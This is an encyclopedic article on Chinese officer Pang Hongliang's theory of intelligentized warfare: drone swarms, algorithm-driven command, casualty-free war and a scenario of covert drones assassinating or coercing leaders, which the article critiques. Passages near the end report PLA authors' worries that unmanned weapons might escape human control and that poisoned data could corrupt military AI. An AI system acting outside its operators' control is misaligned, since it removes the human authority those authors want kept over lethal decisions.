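# Pang Hongliang on intelligentized warfare

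## Pang's career and first writings, 2004 to 2016

Pang Hongliang (庞宏亮) is a Chinese military scholar and an officer in the People's Liberation Army (PLA). He writes about intelligentized warfare (智能化战争), the Chinese term for the form of war that PLA theorists expect next, in which artificial intelligence and unmanned systems are decisive. His best-known book was published in Shanghai in 2018 and has been translated into Japanese. Takagi's *New Tech, New Concepts* cites the translation as a source on Chinese plans for AI in war. But Pang seems to have taken up the subject earlier, in 2004, when the PLA was still working out how to use computers and networks.

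Most of the available information about Pang's career comes from the author note to the Japanese edition, as copied by the reader nishio in *智能化戦争*, a page of notes on the book. It describes Pang as an associate professor at the College of National Security of the National Defense University (国防大学), the PLA's university for senior officers. He has a doctorate in strategy and the rank of senior colonel (大校), which lies between colonel and major general. He belongs to China's association for artificial intelligence, has been a special guest on the television programme *Jiangwutang* (讲武堂), has led or joined fifteen military projects, and has written more than twenty papers for major journals inside and outside the armed forces. The note also lists a scholarly book from 2004, *Intelligentized Warfare*, which is the important item for the history of the idea.

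All of this comes from a single author note, which is meant to help sell a book. A publisher has little reason to get a rank or a post wrong, but the 2004 book deserves more caution because the claim that Pang was early to the subject depends heavily on it.

### The sequence of forms of war

Pang's term belongs to a widely shared scheme in which Chinese military theorists divide the history of war into "forms" (形态), distinguished mainly by technology. On 20 June 2019, 81.cn (2019) carried an article from the military theory page of the *PLA Daily* (解放军报), the army's official newspaper, that carefully defines a form of war as a historical stage of war whose chief mark is the technical character of the main weapons. On this definition, forms differ in the technology of the equipment, the organization of the forces, and the way they fight. A qualitative change in equipment is fundamental and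 decisive, while changes in organization and fighting derive from it and are secondary marks. Even so, a new form has arrived only when all three have changed, one after another.

In *共軍對智能化戰爭之認知與啟示*, published in Taiwan's air force journal, 謝 (2020) reports that the PLA sees intelligentized warfare as the fifth generation of warfare. The first four are cold-weapon warfare (blades and bows), hot-weapon warfare (gunpowder), mechanized warfare (decided by tanks, aircraft, ships and firepower) and informatized warfare (信息化战争, decided by sensors, networks and precision weapons). 謝 also judged that the PLA was then at an early stage of watching, exploring and experimenting.

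The 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy* gives a more abstract account of the middle steps. The book comes from the Academy of Military Science (军事科学院), the PLA's main research institute for military theory. As 飯田 (Masafumi Iida) summarizes the account in *人民解放軍から見た人工知能の軍事に対するインパクト* (2020), war has three ingredients: matter, energy and information. Mechanized armies won by using matter and energy to destroy the enemy's people and equipment. Then information and communication technology advanced rapidly, armies adopted it, and Chinese theorists began to think of future war as a contest in which information matters most.

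*PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs* (Iida, 2022), the English version of the same study, describes what PLA writers expect the next step to look like. AI and human officers would make decisions together, each covering for the other's weaknesses. Unmanned systems would do most of the fighting at the front, and people would move to the rear, where they would decide strategy and command campaigns. The battlefield would spread into virtual space, including the minds of national leaders and commanders. Iida reports that, in the Chinese debate, whether these changes amount to a revolution depends on how far AI develops.

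The whole scheme rests on the premise that new technology produces new forms of war, which PLA thinkers traditionally express as "technology determines tactics". Elsa Kania, an American analyst of the PLA, suggested in The Strategy Bridge's *数字化* (2017) that this way of thinking could make the PLA more willing than other armies to experiment with AI and devise new theories for it. But someone who classifies wars by their equipment will also be tempted to announce a new form of war whenever impressive equipment appears, before anyone has reorganized an army around it or fought with it. The three-part test in the *PLA Daily* offers some protection against this because new weapons alone do not pass it.

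Not everyone in China accepts that AI starts a new stage. In *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义*, Jia Zifang of China Foreign Affairs University and Wang Dong of Peking University examined how AI affects the units, structure and processes of an informatized force (贾 and 王, 2020). They take a modest view of present-day AI, which they say consists mostly of applications of artificial neural networks, in essence tools for processing data under definite rules. These tools make each unit more capable and make unmanned units cheaper. That allows the force's structure to shift towards decentralized networks that rearrange themselves during tactical fighting and larger campaigns, and that survive damage better. AI also speeds up the "Boyd loop", the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting that the American colonel John Boyd described.

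贾 and 王 conclude that these changes, though large, make an informatized force better at what it already does. They call the result informatized war based on intelligent units, and they expect it to strengthen the conventional deterrence of great powers without affecting nuclear stability.

The disagreement is partly about labels, but it matters in practice because an army that expects a fifth form of war, rather than a better version of the fourth, has a reason to rebuild itself instead of continuing its existing programme.

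### The 2004 book

The idea of a technology-driven revolution in war already existed in China when Pang's book appeared. In *The Revolution in Military Affairs*, Chang (1995) had described a revolution in military technology centred on electronic information technology, and expected 21st-century battles to depend on the use of information. Official strategy changed more slowly. In the 1990s, after watching the American performance in the Gulf War, the PLA prepared for "local wars under high-tech conditions". According to You (2004), in *China's Emerging National Defense Strategy*, the PLA revised this goal in 2002 to regional war under the condition of informatization (other chronologies put the change in 2004), and information technology replaced mechanization as the direction of modernization.

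In 2004 the official programme had only just reached the fourth form of war, so a book about the fifth was one stage ahead of it. In theory the stages follow one another, but in practice they overlap. The PLA had still not finished with the third stage in 2017, when the Party was giving 2020 as the date by which mechanization would be "basically achieved", according to China Daily's *世界一流军队 (shìjiè yīliú jūnduì)* (2017).

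The author note gives the 2004 book's title and year but not its publisher or contents. It also doesn't connect the book with the one of 2018, which has the same phrase in its title. It is therefore unclear what Pang meant by "intelligent", though he can hardly have meant what the word suggests now. Deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, had its breakthrough in image recognition only in 2012. In March 2004 the Pentagon's research agency DARPA held a race for driverless vehicles across the Mojave Desert, and none finished. The best covered about seven miles of a course of roughly 140. A writer that year could see armed drones under remote control, guided weapons that found their own targets, and software that helped staff officers plan. Pang might have extrapolated intelligentized warfare from any of these.

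Chinese official texts have also used "intelligent" in a weaker sense to describe individual weapons, much as English speakers talk of smart bombs, without implying that war as a whole has changed its form. Pang's title applies the word to war, which is some evidence, though weak, that he meant the stronger sense.

If the note is right about the book, Pang was using the phrase "intelligent warfare" thirteen years before the date usually given for its appearance. Masaaki Yatsuzuka, in an October 2019 commentary for Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies (NIDS), wrote that the phrase began to appear in Chinese papers and newspapers around 2017. That is probably when it became common. Pang's earlier use doesn't show that he coined the phrase, or that the people who took it up in 2017 had read him.

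### The article of January 2016

On 28 January 2016 the *PLA Daily* published Pang's article "The Intelligentization Military Revolution Starts to Dawn" (智能化军事革命曙光初现), and the Ministry of National Defense posted it on its website. Its argument is available here only secondhand, through Kania, who cites the article to support her statement that close study of American defence programmes, including the Third Offset, influenced the PLA's first thinking about AI.

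Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel launched the Third Offset in November 2014 to restore an American military lead that China and Russia were eroding. The name refers to two earlier US attempts to make up for an opponent's numbers with technology, first with nuclear weapons in the 1950s and then with precision weapons, sensors and stealth from the 1970s. The third attempt focused on robotics, autonomy and AI. Its proponents' favourite image was the centaur, a human-machine team in which the human supplied intuition and the machine supplied speed.

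The second offset had supplied much of the equipment of informatized war. If the Americans were now seeking a third set of technologies, a theorist who already had the Chinese sequence in mind could take it as a sign that the next form of war was on its way. Kania's citation does not establish whether Pang reasoned in exactly these steps. The title does show that he was writing about a military revolution (军事革命), a term that also covers the American "revolution in military affairs". Kania remarks that the distinction between the two means less to the PLA. The title also places the revolution's beginning in the present, since 曙光初现 means the first light of dawn.

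Senior officers at the time were using the same word for a smaller change. Major General Wang Kebin, who had run the informatization department of the PLA's General Staff, wrote in 2015 that China's information revolution was passing through three phases, "digitalization", "networkization" and now "intelligentization". Wang thus treated intelligentization as the last part of the information revolution, while Pang's title presents it as a separate revolution. With Pang's article of January 2016, PLA officers had published both views. 贾 and 王 would take up much the same disagreement in 2020.

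Kania traces much of the PLA's excitement about AI to the spring of 2016, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. By April the journal *China Military Science* had printed a summary of a workshop on what the match meant for military command. Pang's article came out some weeks before the match began, so the American programme is more likely than the match to have prompted it.

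Reasoning from other countries' plans was common in this literature. Yatsuzuka notes that Chinese writers on intelligentized warfare regularly treat the United States and Russia as the precedent, and gives as an example a *PLA Daily* commentary of December 2017 that pointed to an American robotics roadmap of 2013 and a Russian military robotics plan of 2014. A rival's roadmap is good evidence of what the rival hopes to build but much poorer evidence of what the technology will do in a war. The reasoning can also become circular, since each side's planners may quote the other's ambitions as proof that the change is real.

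### The official documents, 2015 to 2019

The government's language changed within four years of Pang's article. The 2015 defence white paper still described the form of war as accelerating towards informatization, and the PLA's task under that year's strategic guideline was to win "informatized local wars". The white paper did use the word "intelligent", but in a weaker sense, in a list of trends in weaponry that the Jamestown Foundation's *The Chinese Military Reforms and Transforms in the "New Era"* quotes as "long-range precision, intelligent, stealthy and unmanned".

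In August 2016 the Joint Staff Department of the Central Military Commission, the PLA's highest body, called for using AI to move the joint command system towards intelligentized command and decision-making. In July 2017 the State Council issued a national AI plan that included roles for the technology in command and control, military simulation and defence equipment.

In his report to the 19th Party Congress on 18 October 2017, Xi Jinping promised, in China Daily's English version, to "speed up development of intelligent military". He tied this to joint operations based on networked information systems. According to Yatsuzuka, the debate in China suddenly became active after the speech. Accounts disagree about whether intelligentization had official standing this early, and Takagi dates the Chinese government's first mention of intelligentized warfare to 2019. That date is compatible with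 Xi's report, because Xi was telling the armed forces what to build, and claiming that war itself was entering another form would have gone further.

The *PLA Daily* article with the three-part definition shows how cautious the official press could still be in June 2019. Its list of the forms of war so far ends with informatized war. It describes current conflicts as a mix of several generations of warfare, moving on the whole towards an advanced stage of informatized war, with intelligent features increasingly visible. Five weeks later, on 24 July, the State Council Information Office published that year's defence white paper, *China's National Defense in the New Era* (2019). The white paper described war as still evolving towards informatized warfare, but added that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon." The Chinese word translated as "intelligent" is 智能化, the same word Pang uses in his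 titles.

Yatsuzuka took the clause to mean that the PLA had reached some consensus on preparing for such a war. He also pointed to a new "military strategic guideline for a New Era", which the PLA may have adopted around January 2019. The PLA does not publish its guidelines, but this one seemed to him to be written with intelligentized warfare in mind. He found the Chinese discussion unclear on how intelligentized warfare differs from informatized warfare.

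There is no evidence that Pang contributed to any of this. He taught at a university for senior officers and wrote in the army's newspaper, so influential people may well have come across his argument. But the idea also had much more powerful advocates. In March 2017, Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who directed the Science and Technology Commission of the Central Military Commission, said that AI would bring about a profound military revolution and warned, "Whoever doesn't disrupt will be disrupted!"

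## The 2018 book on algorithms, unmanned weapons and casualties

In 2018 the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences Press published Pang's *21世纪战争演变与构想：智能化战争*, roughly "The Evolution and Conception of War in the 21st Century: Intelligentized Warfare". Its two main arguments are that an army's software will matter more than the strength of its weapons, and that unmanned weapons will reduce the political harm a government suffers at home from fighting, above all from having its own troops killed or captured.

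Gogatsu Shobo Shinsha published the Japanese translation in May 2021 under a longer title, 中国軍人が観る「人に優しい」新たな戦争 知能化戦争, or "A New, 'People-Friendly' Kind of War as Seen by a Chinese Soldier: Intelligentized Warfare". The blurb presents it as the next Chinese concept of war after *Unrestricted Warfare*, a 1999 book by two air force colonels that became notorious abroad. The Chinese title doesn't mention being friendly to people, so the phrase may be the Japanese publisher's rather than Pang's. No later book or article by Pang seems to have become known outside China, though he may well have kept writing.

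The fullest account of the book's contents is nishio's terse notes on the Japanese edition. Takagi cites a few pages of the same edition, mostly on attacking an enemy's leaders. Everything below about Pang's argument relies on these two readers of the translation. People taking notes tend to record an author's conclusions and leave out the reasons, so some gaps in the argument may come from the notes rather than the book.

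The Japanese security analyst Watanabe Yoshikazu, 渡部 (2025), in *中国のAI 軍事革命（智能化戦争への挑戦）*, calls the Chinese edition well known and credits it with a definition of intelligentized warfare. The definition describes integrated war on land, at sea, in the air, in space, in the electromagnetic and cyber domains and in human cognition, in which armies use intelligent weapons and matching methods, supported by an "internet of things" (networked devices that exchange data). Iida found almost the same words in a 2019 article by Li Minghai, who belonged to the same college of the National Defense University as Pang. Li may have borrowed from Pang, or both may have used a formula circulating at the college.

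### From soldiers to algorithms

Pang's argument about command starts with the individual soldier. According to nishio's notes, each soldier in the past processed information separately, making sense of what was in front of him and acting on it. Armies then acquired the means to send information over long distances in real time, which let units exchange information constantly with a central command and move as one.

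Better sensors then strain this arrangement, because they collect more data than the communication links can carry, and more reaches the centre than the people there can take in. Software therefore has to do part of the work. In competition between armies, Pang argues, better algorithms let one person handle more unmanned craft and draw on more data for each decision, until the gap between two sides' weapons is almost entirely a gap between their algorithms.

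PLA writers generally agreed on the part about human attention. According to an article in the *PLA Daily* on 18 May 2021, the Boyd loop shrank from about three days in the Gulf War of 1991 to three hours in Kosovo in 1999, 19 minutes in Afghanistan in 2001, ten minutes in Iraq in 2003, and close to real time in Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020. These figures fit what Pang says about faster links better than what he says about algorithms. Putting the camera and the missile on the same aircraft takes clever engineering but not much AI, and it largely explains why the drones over Nagorno-Karabakh were quick, since nobody had to pass the target to another unit.

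Pang's premise about bandwidth also seems to conflict with his history, which describes a move towards centralization. If the links can't carry all the data to the centre, the obvious remedy is to process it where the sensors are and send back only the results. A drone that can recognize a tank needs to transmit only a position and a label, not an hour of video. But then many decisions can also be made away from the centre, as in the decentralized networks that 贾 and 王 expect. The notes don't record how Pang deals with this.

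### What an algorithm gap would be worth

The following numbers are an illustration and do not come from Pang. Two armies each have 100 equally skilled drone operators and identical drones. An operator can control two drones in the first army and twenty in the second, so the first can fly 200 drones and the second 2,000.

The factor of ten could come from software that lets each drone operate for longer with less human attention. Suppose that a drone needs *a* minutes of its operator's attention and can then operate alone for *s* minutes. One operator can attend to $(a+s)/a$ drones before the first needs attention again. With ten minutes of attention and ten of independence, that makes two drones. If better software cuts the attention to one minute and extends the independence to nineteen, the same operator can manage twenty drones without becoming any more skilled. Each drone then gets three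 minutes of human attention an hour instead of thirty, so the software has to be good enough to control it for the other 57.

A force with ten times as many units can have far more than ten times the fighting power. The English engineer Frederick Lanchester published a model of aimed fire during the First World War in which a force's strength is the quality of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units. Under this model, each of the 200 drones would have to be a hundred times as effective as each of the 2,000 for the two forces to be equal. Real battles rarely follow Lanchester's equations closely, but the calculation shows why someone might think software could outweigh differences in armour, speed or range.

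It also shows that the claim assumes a supply of hardware, since the second army still needs 2,000 drones and an algorithm can't manufacture them. Pang's "almost entirely" is plausible where the hardware is cheap and both sides can get plenty of it. It looks wrong for submarines or long-range missiles, which take years to build, because production still limits the force. Software is also easier to steal and copy than a shipyard, so a lead in algorithms might not last.

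Reliability is also a problem, because an army that runs one program on 2,000 drones can make the same mistake 2,000 times. A *PLA Daily* article of 7 May 2020 on the risks of AI in war warned that algorithms built on big data are still vulnerable to poisoned data, and that in war each side will naturally try to break into the other's systems. 渡部 reports that the PLA recognizes how hard it is to develop trustworthy AI while keeping its communications secure in a high-intensity conflict. If the enemy jams the links, an operator with twenty drones is worse off than one with two, unless the drones can finish the job alone.

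### Wars without casualties

According to nishio's summary, Pang argues that the prospect of mass death from nuclear retaliation has deterred war until now, but that once unmanned weapons do most of the fighting, soldiers will no longer die or be captured, and war will be less politically damaging.

The historical example is Kosovo, where, according to the book, the United States suffered no casualties in 1999, and the idea of war with zero casualties spread. After that, sending people to fight another country's robots becomes too politically damaging, and war becomes a fight between machines.

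The Kosovo example is weaker than it looks. NATO lost nobody in combat, but two American pilots died in a helicopter accident while training in Albania, and Yugoslav forces captured three American soldiers and held them for a month. Crewed aircraft did nearly all the bombing, so the low losses came from flying high, using precision weapons and facing a weak opponent. The expectation of zero deaths also didn't keep the United States out of later wars. It lost nearly 7,000 service members in Afghanistan and Iraq, and although Americans came to dislike both wars, their governments kept fighting for years despite the deaths. The public's tolerance for casualties probably depends on how much it thinks is at stake, and most Americans thought little was at stake in Kosovo.

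Pang then asks whether a state needs to conquer and hold territory, which gets soldiers killed, to achieve its political purpose. Breaking the enemy's will directly would get fewer soldiers killed. His example is the killing of Osama bin Laden in 2011.

This step resolves a difficulty in the previous one, whether or not Pang meant it to. If machines fight only machines, the side that loses its machines has lost only money, and it isn't clear why it should give in. It will give in if the winner's machines can now reach something it values more, which in practice means people. Pang chooses the leadership as the target.

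Neither of his cases shows leaders' deaths replacing occupation, though. About 50,000 NATO-led troops moved into Kosovo after the bombing. American commandos, not robots, killed bin Laden, nearly ten years into an American war in Afghanistan that lasted another ten. Bin Laden also led a terrorist network, and the raid was meant to kill him, whereas a state that attacks another government usually wants to make that government do something.

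### The remote assassination scenario

Pang illustrates the attack on leaders with a scenario of remote assassination, in which an unmanned weapon kills a policymaker, a senior official or a military commander and leaves no evidence. According to nishio's notes, the method is attractive because it is fast, since it acts directly on the people who make and carry out policy, and the shock to everyone around them makes it highly intimidating.

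Takagi describes a somewhat different operation from the same part of the book. A tiny machine, perhaps disguised as a small animal, slips into the room of a president, a legislator or a theatre commander. At the right moment it threatens the target or the target's family. It may use lethal or non-lethal means, drugs, or a form of mind control not yet invented, and it can project text, speech or pictures to deliver demands. In this scenario the leader stays alive and obeys. Takagi connects it with direct control of the enemy's will, which he considers the core of the whole concept.

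Pang acknowledges that killing a country's leaders may enrage its people and make its policies more radical. He therefore proposes starting with public opinion warfare, the use of media and messages to sway a population. The attacker would first destroy the leaders' legitimacy and strike only once their own citizens despise them. Takagi adds that the manipulation would prepare citizens to accept the change of policy when their leaders yield.

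The reply helps with the killing but makes the coercion harder. A blackmailed president is useful only if people still obey his orders, and they may not if the country despises him. Secrecy also conflicts with intimidation, because a threat works when the target knows who is making it and what will end it. If the attacker leaves no trace, the survivors may not know whose demands to meet, and if they do know, they can retaliate.

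A real case from two years after the book came out counts against the theory. On 3 January 2020 an American MQ-9 Reaper drone killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani with Hellfire missiles. The Shanghai philosopher Li Xia (2020), in *无人机揭开新战争范式的面纱*, called it a textbook surgical strike and noted the tension it caused between the two countries. Iran answered within days with ballistic missiles against bases in Iraq, and more than 100 American soldiers suffered brain injuries. The strike differed somewhat from the operation Pang described, because Washington had acknowledged it and hadn't first turned Iranians against Soleimani. Still, the case suggests that the backlash he worried about is the normal result.

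The mind control makes the technical half of the scenario sound more eccentric than it is. In February 2020, a *PLA Daily* article that Iida summarizes recommended small explosive drones for assassination as simpler, cheaper and safer for the attacker than missiles or commandos.

### Swarms

The other method that stands out in nishio's notes is the swarm, a large number of small unmanned craft that coordinate. Pang's reasons for using swarms are that they easily evade existing defences and keep operating when the enemy destroys some of the craft.

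Other Chinese writers addressed the economics. Lan Shunzheng, a think-tank researcher whom Iida cites, expected 3D printing to make small drones cheap enough for swarms of hundreds or thousands. A swarm can combine drones for scouting, jamming and attack, and it forces the defender to use expensive weapons on cheap targets. A defence that shoots down nine out of ten incoming weapons lets through one missile from a salvo of ten, but a hundred drones from a swarm of a thousand.

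That calculation assumes that the defender has to shoot the drones down individually. An article in the *PLA Daily* of 21 July 2021 treated drone and counter-drone operations as two halves of one contest, and said the defender had a wider range of tools because it could use ordinary air defences as well as purpose-built systems. Armenia fought back in Nagorno-Karabakh with its own drones, mobile counter-drone equipment and shoulder-fired missiles, but still lost. Jamming, however, can affect many drones at once, and is a particular danger to swarms because they rely on communication between drones. How hard swarms are to stop will depend on how well they work when that communication is jammed.

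### Cheaper for whom?

Armies have now used drones in large wars, and soldiers have continued to die. In Nagorno-Karabakh, Azerbaijan had the better drones and won in 44 days, but it still reported about 2,900 of its own soldiers dead. In Ukraine, the Russian outlet Mediazona and the BBC had confirmed the names of more than 100,000 Russian military dead by April 2025, a minimum figure. In February of that year, President Zelensky put Ukraine's military dead at over 46,000, and at about the same time Roman Kostenko, a Ukrainian member of parliament, estimated that drones were causing some 70 per cent of casualties on both sides.

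Pang could fairly reply that this isn't the war he described, because his prediction concerns armies that have taken their people out of the fight. Both armies here kept their infantry and added drones, most of which had a human pilot, often within range of the enemy. Still, the war shows that an army can use drones on a huge scale without getting any closer to zero deaths, because someone has to hold the ground and the other side's drones attack whoever does. It also counts against the idea that public intolerance of casualties will lead armies to take people off the battlefield, at least in a war that both governments treat as vital.

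If fear of losses is one of the things that hold governments back from war, removing it should make some of them more willing to fight. Iida found PLA authors who raised the same worry. But unmanned weapons would spare a government only its own dead. It would still have to reckon with the cost of the machines, sanctions, and the enemy's response. The effect should be greatest where the enemy can do little, in raids and small interventions against weak opponents. According to the notes, Pang argues that war becomes less politically damaging, but they record no answer to this objection.

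nishio's own complaint is about the word "friendly". The people who survive are on the technologically advanced side, while those on the other side die in drone attacks, so the war is friendly only to one's own nationals. nishio does concede that killing a few leaders may be kinder, by head count, than killing many civilians. Kosovo supports the complaint: Human Rights Watch counted about 500 civilian dead from the bombing that cost NATO nobody in combat. Huang Zhong (2020), in *智能武器*, makes the corresponding point about states and expects intelligent weapons to widen the gap in power between North and South.

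But cheap drones can also help the weaker side. Li Xia's other example is the attack of 14 September 2019 on two Saudi oil facilities. According to the reports he used, Yemen's Houthi movement sent ten low-end drones and cut Saudi output by 5.7 million barrels a day, about half of the country's production and 5 per cent of the world's. Saudi Arabia and the United States blamed Iran. A weak force that can do such damage gives the stronger side's public a reason to feel the war, but it does not make the war more humane.

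### Nuclear deterrence

Pang's starting point leaves a question about nuclear weapons unresolved. If fear of nuclear retaliation has kept the peace, unmanned armies don't obviously change that, because retaliation would still fall on cities full of people. Pang's only reply in the notes is that unmanned war kills fewer people. nishio thinks that nuclear retaliation remains as dangerous as ever between great powers, so they would prefer deniable killing, and that countries without nuclear weapons, such as Japan, might not be shown even that much restraint.

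Chinese scholars disagree about how AI affects nuclear stability. Jia and Wang think that AI leaves it intact. Huang expects a state that is losing an intelligentized war to be tempted to use tactical nuclear weapons to gain at least a local initiative. That is a serious problem for the idea of a bloodless contest of machines, since the losing side may still resort to nuclear weapons.

In the *PLA Daily* article of May 2020 on the risks of AI, the danger comes earlier, before either side has lost. AI leaves each side less time to decide and react, which gives it a stronger reason to strike first. Pang's assassination scenario would make this worse. A nuclear-armed government that believed a mouse-sized machine could kill its leaders without warning might well give more people the authority to launch, or plan to launch sooner.

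## How analysts outside China have read Pang, 2017 to 2026

Few analysts outside China have cited Pang, and they have used his work in different ways. Elsa Kania cites his January 2016 newspaper article, but her examples of Chinese books on intelligentized warfare are two from 2019 and 2020, not his. 渡部 refers to the Shanghai edition of the 2018 book in two footnotes. Iida's survey of the debate sets out the arguments of more than twenty Chinese writers, but not Pang's. Iida relied mostly on newspapers and journals, so he could easily have missed a book.

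The exception is Takagi, a colonel in Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force, who based much of his 2022 account of Chinese thinking on the Japanese translation.

### Takagi's article of 2022

The Pentagon's 2021 report on the Chinese military defined intelligentized warfare as the wider use of AI and other advanced technology at every level of war. Takagi warned Americans that this definition left out what he thought was the most distinctive part of the Chinese idea, the attack on human cognition, meaning what an enemy's leaders and citizens perceive, believe and decide. He argued that such an attack would appeal to Beijing because a conventional invasion of Taiwan would be difficult and could draw the United States into a long war.

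The footnotes in the version of the article on the Japanese defence ministry's website show how much of this relies on Pang. Takagi writes that "Chinese thinkers" have clearly stated that the core of intelligentized warfare is direct control of the enemy's will, and his footnote cites a single page of Pang. He also writes that Chinese strategists expect AI to make even recent information-age strategies obsolete, and that Chinese theorists believe information technology has reached its limits. He cites the same twenty pages of Pang for both claims. None of the page references supports the argument about Taiwan, which appears to be Takagi's own.

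Takagi adds that Pang wasn't alone, but his footnote for what "many Chinese theorists" think cites an American article. Iida offers better evidence. He cites Dong Jianmin, who wrote in a Chinese defence newspaper in 2019 that "cognitive combat" aimed to control the enemy's thoughts and consciousness. In January 2020 Li Yi wrote in the *People's Daily* about wearing down enemy commanders' ability to decide and their will to resist. So the interest in cognition was common, but Li Yi's methods were cultural communication and guiding public opinion, which are much more ordinary than a tiny machine in the president's room.

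Four years later, Takagi put considerably less emphasis on control of the enemy's will, which he had called the core of intelligentized warfare. In *How China Views the Cognitive Element of a War for Taiwan*, Takagi (2026) describes the intimidation of leaders and the direct manipulation of senior decision-makers as still largely theoretical. By then he had studied the military theory essays that the *PLA Daily* printed in 2023 and 2024. These dealt mainly with practical uses of AI, and the writers who discussed cognition mostly meant persuading large numbers of people.

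### The disputed definition

渡部 credits a definition of intelligentized warfare to Pang's book but gives no page number. Yatsuzuka (2019), in *China's 2019 National Defense White Paper and Intelligent Warfare*, had already credited the definition to Li Minghai, Pang's colleague at the National Defense University. Iida cites page 35 of the second 2019 issue of *Qianxian*, a journal of the Beijing Party committee, as its source.

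If the sentence is in Pang's book, he published it before that article came out. But there are reasons to doubt that it is there. Takagi cited the translation by page, yet he attributed this definition to several Chinese researchers and cited a report from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies (NIDS), where Iida and Yatsuzuka worked. The Japanese wording in 渡部 is also almost identical to what Takagi took from that report. Both contain the odd phrase インテリジェント（智能）化した武器装備, "intelligentized weapons", which combines a borrowed English word with a Chinese one in brackets. Two people translating the same Chinese sentence separately would be unlikely to both choose that phrase.

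渡部 knew the institute's work, because he cites a paper by Yatsuzuka in the same article. He most likely took the definition from an NIDS text and attributed it to the best-known book on the subject. In that case Li is the earliest known author, and Pang may never have written the sentence. Checking the Shanghai edition could settle whether he did.

### Signed opinion and doctrine

The definition was one officer's formula, whoever wrote it. Bassler and Noon (2021), in *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead*, reported that the PLA had not yet adopted a definition of intelligentization or a formal plan for it. They described the theorists' writings as useful but not authoritative. Some caution was warranted in reading them, since one of the theorists expected Star Wars to "become a reality".

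Takagi says that Pang's scenario is not an official plan. He recalls that *Unrestricted Warfare* never became official strategy, but that its English edition, subtitled *China's Master Plan to Destroy America*, misled journalists and policymakers. Yet he also writes that Xi Jinping has officially adopted the theory Pang had been studying for nearly two decades. His evidence is the 2019 defence white paper, which mentions intelligentized warfare in a clause and does not mention coercing leaders with miniature robots. The government's use of the term does not show that it has adopted everything Pang published about it.

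Part of the difficulty is that the PLA publishes little doctrine, meaning binding instructions on how to fight. In November 2020 the Central Military Commission issued a trial outline for joint operations but kept the text secret. Outsiders therefore have to rely on other sources, some more authoritative than others. A signed article in the *PLA Daily* has an editor's approval but represents only its author's views.

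A textbook is better evidence, because a university uses it to teach future commanders. In *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, Mayer (2025) argues that the 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, from Pang's own university, made intelligentized warfare the dominant model of future conflict, and calls this a decisive turn in doctrine. The textbook suggests that the general idea had spread well beyond a few enthusiasts. But "doctrine" may be too strong a word, since officers can study a theory for years without receiving orders to carry it out.

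For *Battlefield Singularity*, Kania (2017) spoke to PLA academics, including some from the National Defense University, and learned that instructors there knew the concept and that some had begun to teach the possible effects of AI on war. She found no agreed theory, and warned that by "the PLA" she didn't mean that its leaders all held the same view.

Papers that circulate only inside the armed forces are probably closer to actual planning, but foreigners rarely see them. In *Total War on Taipei*, Wang and Beauchamp-Mustafaga (2026) describe one from March 2025 about how to capture and subdue Taipei quickly. Its objective, breaking the Taiwanese people's will to fight, is close to Pang's, but its methods are more physical. The attacker would cut the city off from outside help, break the systems that keep it working and prevent it from recovering, while also destroying its "cognitive cohesion".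 Wang and Beauchamp-Mustafaga note that even this concept is not yet doctrine.

### Who gives the orders

In a 2016 article, Pang announced a military revolution, but Iida found PLA writers divided on whether AI would bring one. Li Shijiang and colleagues at the National Defense University compared AI with gunpowder and the steam engine, while Ren Zehua and Jing Bing of the Army Infantry College called intelligentized warfare the highest form of informatized warfare. Iida attributes the disagreement to different forecasts of AI's progress. None of the writers he surveyed thought that AI would matter little, so Pang is representative on that point.

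The forecasts also affect how much authority an army should give to machines. Yuan Yun and colleagues at the Academy of Military Science proposed a division by level of command:

- At the tactical level, AI would select targets and approve attacks in air defence, missile defence and network defence, where people react too slowly. A human would still command directly if the operation was politically sensitive, had a special objective or took place in a complex environment.
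- At the campaign level, where commanders plan operations and allocate resources, AI would receive part of the authority.
- At the strategic level, humans would decide when fighting starts and stops and would control weapons capable of killing on a large scale. AI would only assist.

Others went further. Li Minghai thought neural networks might one day make strategic decisions with no human involved. Kania's title comes from some PLA thinkers' forecast of a battlefield "singularity", the point at which combat would move too fast for human minds to follow. People would then keep ultimate authority without taking part in each decision. Wang Ronghui of the Army Academy of Armored Forces disagreed, arguing that machines can't surpass human creativity and that people will stay at the centre of command. Iida found no consensus among the writers, who hadn't even settled on a term for decisions that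 people and machines make together.

Neither nishio nor Takagi reports any rule of Pang's for authorizing attacks. Pang's remote assassination scenario would fit badly with Yuan's rule. Killing or blackmailing a president is so politically sensitive that Yuan's rule would require a human to command it directly. But a machine hiding in a guarded building might give itself away by transmitting, so it would have to choose the right moment alone.

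### The PLA Daily in 2023

Takagi (2025), in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, used a much larger body of evidence than his article of 2022. He examined all the military theory articles that the *PLA Daily* printed in 2023, about 370 of them, and found that 132 referred to intelligentization. (He chose that year because Xi had used the word three times at the Party Congress of October 2022. He is wrong to say that the 2017 Congress didn't mention the concept, since Xi's report that year called for faster development of an intelligent military.)

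Forty of the articles proposed uses of AI in military decision-making, and 27 dealt with unmanned weapons. Only 14 were about operations in the cognitive domain, roughly one in ten of those that mentioned intelligentization. By this count, Pang's interest in algorithms and unmanned weapons was much more typical than his plans for the enemy's leaders.

Some writers on command expected AI to take over in three phases. At first a commander would ask a language model about similar wars in history. Later the model would draft plans for reconnaissance, for firing and eventually for whole operations. In the last phase AI would dominate the process from planning to combat. Others insisted that people would always decide who wins.

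Many of the authors also saw dangers. Unmanned weapons might escape human control, and biased training data might make them malfunction. Much of the data an army collects in war is unlabelled, and the enemy deliberately corrupts some of it, so methods that work on the civilian internet may fail on the battlefield. Military operations might also move too fast for politicians to direct, turning a crisis into an unintended war. Some authors expected violent conflict to become more frequent, a worry Iida had also encountered.

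According to Takagi, they remained keen because they expected AI to change the rules of war and wanted China to write the new ones. Their slogan was that first-class armies design wars and second-class armies respond to them. One argument was that AI might remove the difficulties of present-day war, just as the motor car ended the manure problem caused by London's 300,000 horses. But the analogy gives no reason to think that AI will solve the problem of bad data, which is a difficulty with AI itself.

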